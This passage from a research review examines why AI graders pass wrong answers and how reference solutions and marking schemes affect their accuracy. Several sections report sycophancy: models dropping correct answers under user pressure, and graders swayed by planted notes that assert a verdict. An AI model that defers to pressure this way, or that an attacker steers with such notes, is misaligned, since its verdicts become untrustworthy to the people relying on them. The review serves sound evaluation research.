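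On average, the models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came in a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when the two answers were presented side by side. When the model's own answer was right and the rival wrong, the averages were 45.2% and 31.1% (the second calculated from the per-model figures). Only GPT-4o mini adopted the rival answer more often in the side-by-side format.

Involving a user therefore raised the rate at which models adopted wrong answers by about 14 points, but they still abandoned a right answer in nearly a third of cases when no user was involved. Deference may not explain the whole increase, because the follow-up also presented the rival argument last and on its own.

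Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the follow-up contained:

| Content of the follow-up | Wrong rival answers adopted | Correct rival answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning with half the sentences removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |

Full reasoning nearly tripled adoption of wrong answers and doubled adoption of correct ones. Kim and Khashabi did not vary the amount of reasoning in the side-by-side condition, the one that resembles grading.

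The clearest sign of deference came from a follow-up that gave no reasoning. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be" a certain letter, the models switched 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% when a neutral template asked them to assess the same answer, also without reasoning. However, some models may have read the user's sentence as an instruction about what to output.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in graders that review agents' work. A planted note asserting a verdict moved these graders far more than a note asking them to check for one. The effect was largest when the note claimed to come from a domain expert and smallest when it claimed to come from an earlier model-based grader, but it was substantial for every source that asserted a belief. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than matching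 false claims of success. Deference to the note's supposed author could produce that result, but a habit of agreeing with the candidate would not.

### A default of belief

People tend to assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, which psychologists call truth-bias. Language models may have learned this bias from human writing. A grader with this bias would pass too many outputs in general, but should pass fewer when it has a reason to be suspicious.

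In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews were lying. Half the reviews were deceptive. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for 4,800 judgements in total. The first prompt was neutral, the second raised the possibility of deception, and the third stated that half the reviews were deceptive. Barkett and colleagues measured truth-bias as the share of reviews that a model called truthful, so a share above 50% indicates a bias.

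The main comparison paired a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, with a non-reasoning model from the same company:

| Company | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 90.8% | o3: 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55.3% | R1: 78.7% |
| Average | 71.0% | 59.3% |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased than non-reasoning models but more truth-biased than people. They compared three pairs of models, and one pair showed the opposite. They tested no people, so the claim about people relies on earlier research. That claim can't hold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which called fewer than half the reviews truthful.

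Some models' verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of reviews truthful under the neutral prompt but 29.0% when the prompt mentioned deception, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 7% of deceptive reviews under the neutral prompt and 32% when told that half were deceptive. These results fit the idea that models judge reviews truthful by default and that suspicion can override this, but suspicion did not reliably make the models more accurate.

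Hotel reviews don't separate an answer from its reasoning, so the study can't show why adding reasoning raises a grader's pass rate. If graders had a general tendency to believe what they read, they should also favor answers given without reasoning. Yet Tu and colleagues' graders rejected most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers until they saw the reasoning. The tendency could explain this only if it were stronger for individual steps than for the answer. That is possible, because each step may be easy to believe and the steps together lead to the conclusion.

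Cai and colleagues provide evidence that explanations make graders more lenient only when they support the answer. They had 14 graders mark answers to questions about images. An ordinary explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for correct ones. Generic explanations made graders slightly less accepting, and explanations taken from a different question raised the rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 points.

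Cai and colleagues also used signal detection theory, which separates how readily a grader accepts answers from how well it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. On average, supporting explanations made graders accept answers more readily but didn't clearly change how well they distinguished correct from wrong. Deference would have this effect, and so would a default tendency to believe if supporting arguments strengthened it.

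### Fluent and confident wording

People who know a subject often write about it clearly and without hedging, so a grader might treat clear, unhedged writing as a sign that an answer is correct. If so, it should pass the same answer more often when the wording is confident than when it is hesitant.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" without changing the substance, and people checked the edited answers. Five graders, each given a reference answer, then marked every version. The table shows how often four of them passed GPT-4's answers. Each cell gives the rates for plain, confident and hedged wording, in that order. We calculated the rates for wrong answers from the published accuracy.

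| Grader | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0%, 90.1%, 47.8% | 53.2%, 38.4%, 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8%, 94.4%, 91.8% | 32.1%, 26.3%, 23.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5%, 86.5%, 88.5% | 8.3%, 8.6%, 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 91.2%, 73.7% | 17.9%, 16.7%, 11.4% |

Graders usually passed fewer answers when the wording was hedged, sometimes far fewer, but confident wording gained almost no extra passes. People who marked a sample of the same material were about 87% accurate whether the wording was hedged, confident or neither. Hedging can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as grader, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

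A candidate that explains a wrong answer without hedging avoids this penalty. But an answer without reasoning has no hedges either, so the penalty doesn't explain why adding reasoning makes a grader more lenient.

Other evidence on tone is mixed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidates sound more assertive shifted outcomes towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline grading protocol. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that adding an emotional tone to the better of two responses flipped many verdicts, while adding it to the worse one flipped almost none, so graders evidently penalised the tone.

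Persuasive style seems to matter less than content. Cai and colleagues generated explanations with 41 persuasion techniques and had three models rate how rhetorical they were. The ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced graders' rejection of wrong answers, and on average the techniques worked no better than a plain justification. The explanations borrowed from other questions made graders stricter, even though they came from the same generator as the matching ones. Fluency may help a supporting argument work, as Tu and colleagues' tests with disrupted reasoning suggest, but it is not enough by itself.

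### Anchoring on a conclusion already in view

In anchoring, people's estimates drift towards a value they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A grader that reads the candidate's conclusion before forming its own might anchor on it in the same way. If so, the conclusion should influence the grader even without reasons, but have less effect on a grader that has already committed to an answer.

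*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examines how seeing an earlier score affects a grader. Eight graders scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight gave lower scores in this condition than with no history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

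It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the usual sense, because a lower anchor should pull the score down further. In a closer test on one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, its score did rise with the earlier score. The result on the creative text looks more like a reaction to the presence of a poor earlier score, or to the other details in the prompt.

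A second experiment more closely resembles showing a grader a candidate's conclusion. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing campaign messages into three compliance categories, and people supplied the correct labels. Showing it a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 to the wrong category it was shown. An older system had misclassified another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly without seeing the older system's labels, but only 11.3% when it saw them.

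So a wrong conclusion can sway a grader even without an argument. But the label was presented to GPT-4.1 as an earlier verdict, which is some reason to defer to it, whereas a candidate's answer is what the grader is meant to check. The scoring experiment also used only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show that a high one would make graders more lenient. The larger problem for the anchoring explanation is that graders in Tu and Cai's experiments see the candidate's conclusion whether or not they see its reasoning. Anchoring may cause some false passes in both conditions, but it explains the increase only if the reasoning strengthens the anchoring effect.

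### Lack of the knowledge needed to check

A grader that can't answer a question may be unable to tell where the reasoning goes wrong. If this explains false passes, they should be concentrated on questions the grader would get wrong, and the reasoning should do little to reduce its accuracy on questions it can answer.

A lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why a grader accepts unchecked reasoning. In Tu and colleagues' tests, a grader that detected this gap could have replied "uncertain". A lack of knowledge isn't always necessary, either. Cai and colleagues' graders answered a set of easy questions with 93.2% accuracy, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers on that set from 84% to 77%.

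### Graders that reason before the verdict

If graders accept reasoning because they don't stop to examine it, thinking first should help. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested how well small Qwen3 models picked the better of two responses from the RewardBench benchmark, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. It helped the smallest model much less on the chat comparisons, where accuracy stayed below 50%.

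Jayarao and colleagues then added misleading cues and measured how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts remained. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one response, consistency was 86.6% without thinking and 91.8% with it. When another model had padded the worse response, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%. Across all six biases tested, thinking raised average consistency from about 85% to 91%.

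These results are encouraging, but a grader can be consistently wrong, and none of the tests compared a grader's ratings of the same answer with and without an argument for it. Cai and colleagues made that comparison with graders that reasoned before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. The increase was 8 to 15% of the scale across this set-up and several alternative rating scales, compared with about 14% under the original procedure.

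Instructions to work step by step can increase a grader's bias. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a structured step-by-step protocol increased the shift towards the more assertive candidate to between 8 and 14 points, though another protocol cut it to 2 points or less. When Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring a summary, the drop caused by the earlier score grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. A warning to ignore the history didn't reduce the drop, although it removed the average loss of accuracy in the compliance task.

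Studies of sycophancy towards users suggest how this could happen. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally makes models' final decisions less sycophantic, but that some models justify giving in with faulty logic, calculation errors or one-sided arguments. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models gave in under pressure as much as non-reasoning ones. A grader might similarly use its thinking to justify the candidate's conclusion instead of checking it. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend on whether the grader starts from the question or from the candidate's argument, though none of these studies tested that directly.

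### Separating the explanations

Most of the explanations are compatible. A lack of knowledge could stop a grader from finding the error, while deference, a tendency to believe by default, or anchoring could lead it to accept the candidate's reasoning when it is uncertain. Fluency is the least convincing as a sole cause, because fluent text that doesn't support the answer doesn't make graders more lenient.

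A general readiness to accept answers probably isn't the full explanation either. It should raise the pass rates for both correct and wrong answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning doesn't fit that pattern, if those figures are accurate.

To separate the explanations, researchers could take a fixed set of correct and wrong answers, show each with and without a supporting argument, and change one other feature at a time:

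| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Attribute the same argument to an expert, a beginner or nobody | False passes fall with the authority of the source |
| Default of belief | Tell the grader that half the answers are wrong | False passes fall, even for bare answers |
| Fluency and confidence | Rewrite the same argument in clumsy, hesitant prose | False passes fall although the argument is unchanged |
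| Anchoring | Make the grader record its own answer before it sees the candidate's | False passes fall, even when the grader's own answer is wrong |
| Lack of knowledge | Use only questions the grader answers correctly alone | Adding the argument no longer raises false passes |

The anchoring test needs both questions the grader can answer and questions it can't. Recording an answer first makes the grader use its own knowledge, so an improvement on questions it can answer could come from either that knowledge or a weaker anchor. When the grader's own answer is wrong, it has little knowledge to use, so an improvement would point to a weaker anchor. Researchers would still have to check that the grader wasn't rejecting every answer that differed from its own, which would also lower the rate at which it passes correct answers.

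## How well do graders judge when the reasoning is itself what must be graded?

In a proof, an exam essay or a legal analysis, a correct conclusion does not determine the grade. Many proof problems already state the conclusion the candidate has to prove. The operator can't hide the reasoning from the grader in these cases, because the reasoning is what must be graded. But the operator can supply a reference solution, which shows one correct argument in full, or a marking scheme, which lists how many marks each part of an argument is worth.

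### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested graders on mathematical solutions that reach the right answer despite a trivial flaw in the reasoning. People were only 6% worse at grading such solutions than at solving the problems. Reasoning models solved the problems almost perfectly, but some frontier models scored as low as 48% when grading the flawed solutions, which suggests that the worst models accepted about half of them.

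In their chains of thought, the models often worked out the answer themselves and then looked for it in the solution, without carefully checking the steps. Knowing the answer may therefore encourage a grader to pass flawed reasoning.

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes a benchmark for sycophancy in grading multimodal mathematical solutions, but its abstract gives no grading results. The 36.03% it reports for GPT-5.2 comes from a different test, in which the model had to solve problems with contradictory conditions.

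### How a marking scheme divides up the judgement

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The candidate has to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The scheme splits the seven points like this:

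| What the proof must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case and set it up | 1 |
| Show by a counting argument that two smaller polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct | 2 |

The scheme also limits the total when an important part is missing or flawed. A proof with a flawed last part can earn at most 5, and a proof that stops after the counting argument can earn at most 3. Stating a theorem without proving that it applies earns nothing, and neither does working through particular examples.

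A grader that follows the scheme looks for the passage that does each job, checks whether the passage proves its claim or merely asserts it, adds up the points and applies the limits. Suppose a candidate writes, "It is well known that two consecutive zero coefficients force a nonreal root." A grader judging whether the whole proof is convincing might accept this sentence. A grader following the scheme has to look for a proof of the claim and won't find one.

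The same method works for legal analysis. The grader reads step 3 to check whether it cites the provision that makes the company liable, instead of judging whether the analysis is convincing. Other checks still require it to evaluate an argument. To award the last two points for the polynomial problem, it must decide whether the proof of that part is complete. The scheme limits the grader to a shorter argument and specifies what that argument must establish, but the grader could still accept a plausible false step.

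### What each kind of material adds

Ma and colleagues tested graders on ProofBench, their collection of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. A team of five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Most of the proofs were weak, with average marks between 1.26 and 3.09 depending on the competition.

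Six graders then marked the same proofs with different materials. In each cell below, the first number is the average distance from the expert mark. The number in brackets is how far the grader's marks were above (+) or below (−) the experts' on average.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
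| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without either kind of material, every grader marked too generously. This alone doesn't show that persuasive writing misled them, because a grader that guessed would also mark a set of mostly weak proofs too high. We also can't turn these figures into a false pass rate, since they measure errors in marks, not pass or fail verdicts.

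The reference solution brought every grader closer to the experts, but the marking scheme helped much more. With the scheme, all six graders also ranked the proofs for each problem more like the experts did, so it did more than make them stricter. Having both materials helped o3 recognise good proofs as well as bad ones. Without them, it over-marked proofs in the 0–2 range by 1.7 points on average and gave proofs in the 5–7 range about 0.8 points less than it did with them.

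Ma and colleagues recommend giving o3 both the marking scheme and the reference solution. With both, its marks were within one point of the experts' 76.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% with neither. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised the average mark for all six graders and slightly increased the average error for the five other than o3. Graders may mark more leniently after seeing an official solution that leaves out routine steps, but the study did not test this explanation.

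The marking scheme helps partly because the experts used the same one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks moved further from the experts'. A grader can use a marking scheme to find mistakes, but also to learn how these particular experts divide the points.

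A mark out of seven is also more useful than a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and then choose one per problem. When it chose by verdict, the chosen proofs earned an average expert mark of 2.48. When it used both materials and took the median mark from five runs, the average was 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have earned 4.62.

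### Errors planted in a correct proof

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. They measured agreement on the resulting 48 solutions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model grader reached 0.70 when given both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

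The two materials raised agreement by only 0.06 on average when each grader took a majority vote of 16 attempts, even though these solutions were altered copies of the reference and should have been fairly easy to compare with it. Some smaller graders, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the materials. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

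Several graders still marked too generously when given both materials. In single attempts, Kimi-K2.5 over-marked by 2.24 points on average, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-marked by 0.69. Switching to the grading prompt from ProofBench or from IMO-GradingBench, another proof-grading dataset, didn't remove the over-marking.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the grader write a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair the justifications are over 16 rounds. An algorithm chooses which justification the grader rates next, favouring those that have scored well or been rated less often. The table compares this method with a majority vote of 16 attempts using the ProofBench prompt. Both methods used the reference solution and the marking scheme.

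| Grader | Agreement with experts | Average over- or under-marking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 → 0.66 | −0.71 → −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 → 0.35 | +2.21 → +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 → 0.63 | +1.33 → +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 → 0.57 | +1.89 → −0.98 |

A candidate answer contains only the case for its own proof. This method may work because it also shows the grader the case for a low mark. But the test covers only six problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

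Training on flawed proofs also helped, but mainly when the grader had the two materials. After Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on machine-written examples, its agreement with the assigned marks on such examples rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the materials and from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. Without the materials, the larger Qwen3.5-27B had marked proofs an average of 3.40 points too low. Training brought its average mark close to the right level, but its agreement was still only 0.06, so it had become less harsh without learning to tell good proofs from bad ones.

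### When a valid solution takes another route

A marking scheme usually comes from one reference solution, so it can undervalue a different argument. The scheme for the polynomial problem accepts two ways of proving the last part, but it also awards two points for a particular counting argument. A correct proof that reached the contradiction without that argument would lose two points if the grader applied the scheme literally.

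Several grading prompts include instructions meant to prevent this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, tells the grader to match the steps of a different valid method to equivalent parts of the scheme, and to credit intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the grader to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls the reference solution "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows one way to earn full marks and that other ways are acceptable.

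This flexibility brings back some of the original difficulty. When a candidate answer departs from the reference solution, the grader has to decide whether an unfamiliar step is valid and whether it serves the same purpose as the expected one. The reference has no matching step to compare it with, so the grader may judge the step by whether it sounds right.

Ma and colleagues compared flexible instructions with strict ones that penalised any departure from the scheme. Under the strict instructions, o3 under-marked and its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10. The average errors of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 0.1, because these graders had been too generous. But their rankings also agreed less with the experts', so the smaller errors seem to come from lower marks overall rather than better judgement. These averages cover all the proofs, so they don't show how the graders marked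 valid alternative solutions.

A grader that applies the marking scheme strictly can still give credit for the wrong things. Ma and colleagues found that their best grader gave too many points to proofs that imitated the scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps. Sometimes it was too harsh, for example when it deducted points twice for the same flaw.

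### Legal exams and the limits of expert agreement

Legal graders face a similar problem, but experts may disagree about what a complete argument must include. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. After a multiple-choice test, candidates write a legal judgment on a practical case. None of the models passed this written part, and model-based graders often disagreed with the official examining committee. We can't tell from disagreement with one committee whether a grader made a mistake or weighed the answer in a way that another qualified examiner might accept.

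In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three human examiners and 26 model-based graders marked the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. The study examines three of the models most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All the graders, human and model, had the question, the official answer and the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation.

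Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is. When the conclusion is correct, unusable reasoning earns 0–1 out of 10, acceptable reasoning 5–6 and good reasoning 7–8. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

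| Essays | Three examiners | Three graders |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 essays) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 essays) | −0.34 | 0.68 |

The graders agreed with each other more than the examiners did, but only because of question 2. The graders' agreement fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer. None of these figures shows that the graders were right, since graders can share a mistake or a preference.

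### The missing section in item C1

Essay C1 shows why the examiners disagreed on question 2. A company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The candidate had to say whether the seller could make the company pay.

According to the official answer, the company had to pay. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change of directors, but Section 1023/1 prevents this when the other party acted in good faith. The candidate reached the same conclusion, reasoning that outsiders could not be presumed to know about the unpublished change and that buying electrical goods was part of the company's business. But it never named Section 1023/1, the decisive exception.

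| Marker | Mark out of 10 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good |
| Examiner C | 8 | Good |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |

All three graders mentioned the missing section in their justifications, so none of them had overlooked it. Examiner A considered the omission decisive, while Examiner B thought the candidate had applied the exception without naming it. The regulation doesn't specify which reading is correct. A check such as "Does the answer cite Section 1023/1?" establishes whether the section is cited, but a marking scheme must also specify how many points to deduct if it isn't.

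Averages hide this disagreement. The examiners' average mark for C1 was 5.3 and the graders' was 5.7, so the graders would look accurate even though no examiner gave a mark near 5. On the three essays with this problem, 22 of the 26 graders gave marks close to those of Examiners B and C, and none consistently matched Examiner A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the grader that agrees best with the whole panel would favour the majority's reading.

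Examiner A and all three graders may have made a plainer mistake on C1. They all credited the candidate with citing Section 1023, and two of the graders also gave credit for citing Section 1022. The published English translation of the essay names only Section 66, which concerns a company's purpose. Unless the translation left something out, the examiner and the graders gave credit for citations the essay doesn't contain.

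GPT-5.4 Mini's marks in the study are harder to defend as differences of interpretation. It gave the three disputed essays 7.5 or 8. Its justifications described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still placed the essays in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. The regulation requires graders to judge the reasoning separately, so this grader wasn't following it.

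On another essay, C4, Examiners B and C thought the conclusion was wrong but gave 4 and 3 points for the reasoning. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro treated the conclusion as correct and gave 4, 4 and 5.5. Claude gave the same mark as Examiner B, although they disagreed about whether the conclusion was correct.

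## Does a reference answer stop a grader from passing wrong answers?

Experts can disagree about what grade a legal essay deserves, but most factual questions and calculations have one right answer. A grader given this answer as a reference only has to compare it with the candidate's. If the reference is correct and the grader follows it, false passes should be rare, however well the candidate argues.

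### References written by a model

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested graders on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for chatbots. Strong graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But graders struggled with mathematics, reasoning and coding, so Zheng and colleagues also showed them a reference answer written by a model, which brought their verdicts closer to people's.

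Many of those references were wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked GPT-4's references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The usual formula is

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

With these numbers, the formula gives ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 chose the right formula and substituted the numbers correctly, but it then changed the first −3 to +3, which made the total zero. It said that the three points lie on one line and so form no triangle. In fact, (−1, 1) is not on the line y = x, which passes through the other two points, (0, 0) and (3, 3).

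A grader that follows this reference will fail a candidate that answers 3 and pass one that answers 0. The remark about the line also makes the zero look like a finding, though it came from an arithmetic error. A reference can therefore itself contain plausible but unsupported reasoning, which the usual grading prompt tells the grader not to question.

### Agreement with people

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the faulty references and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts marked each response and had to mark it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, about 13% of the total.

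Five of the six models then served as graders. Each graded the responses without a reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with a reference that a human had written or corrected. The graders could reason before deciding, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts.

They measured agreement between the graders and the analysts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

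Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.48 would mean they agreed on 74% of responses, and a kappa of 0.68 would mean they agreed on 84%.

Each cell below gives kappa with no reference, with the grader's own answer and with the human reference, in that order.

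| Grader | All questions | Questions the grader answered correctly | Questions the grader answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42, 0.53, 0.78 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.74 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.72 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38, 0.37, 0.63 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.59 |
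| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25, 0.43, 0.63 | 0.31, 0.37, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.29, 0.55 |

The human reference helped every grader, especially on questions the grader had answered incorrectly itself. GPT-4o's agreement on those questions rose from 0.21 to 0.67. This supports the explanation that graders accept bad reasoning partly because they lack the knowledge to check it.

Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak grader with good references can beat a strong grader with model-written ones. When graders marked one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers. The order reversed when graders had to pick the more correct of two responses, with Qwen reaching 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64. Qwen with human references beat GPT-4o with no reference in both formats.

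The analysts used the same human references as the graders and were told to follow a reference even if they noticed an error in it. Some of their agreement with the graders may therefore come from the shared references. This probably matters less here than it did for the proof-marking schemes, because most of these questions have one definite answer and the researchers had each new response checked at least twice.

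Kappa also falls both when a grader passes a wrong answer and when it fails a right one, so these figures don't show how much false passes fell. But Krumdick and colleagues report that human references lowered the overall error rate. They also found that graders passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and that human references narrowed this gap.

### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

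A human-written reference might help because it is correct or because people explain things differently from models. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, after people had confirmed it was correct | 0.61 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 |
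| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the top two conditions was not statistically significant, so an operator may not need people to write the references. Somebody does need to check them, because a subtly wrong reference was much worse than none, although an irrelevant one did no harm.

The wrong references mostly made graders fail correct responses. They caused few false passes, because a wrong response matches a wrong reference only if it contains the same mistake. Such matches are probably more common when similar models wrote the response and the reference.

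Model-based graders made better use of human references than simpler programs did. Krumdick and colleagues tried several programs that chose whichever of two responses was more similar to the reference. The best of these, which used OpenAI's text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), reached a kappa of 0.38. ROUGE, an older measure of overlapping words, reached 0.26. With the same references, the worst model-based grader reached 0.50 and the best reached 0.87.

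### The grader's own answer as the reference

When no correct answer is available, the grader can write its own reference answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested a prompt that has the grader do this before comparing two responses. GPT-4o scored only 56.57% with this prompt.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined when a self-written reference helps. In the study, 11 graders marked single answers from three weaker candidates on 21 tasks. In the ordinary condition, the grader was prompted to solve the problem itself and then compare its answer with the candidate's. In the other condition, the grader first answered the question in a separate step, without seeing the candidate's answer, and the grading prompt then included the grader's answer as a reference.

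Graders that were told to solve the problem still marked leniently. On MMLU-Pro, they passed 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. Being able to answer a question also helped a grader surprisingly little in judging answers to it. Once Lin and colleagues accounted for whether the candidate was right, the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. When graders had the earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

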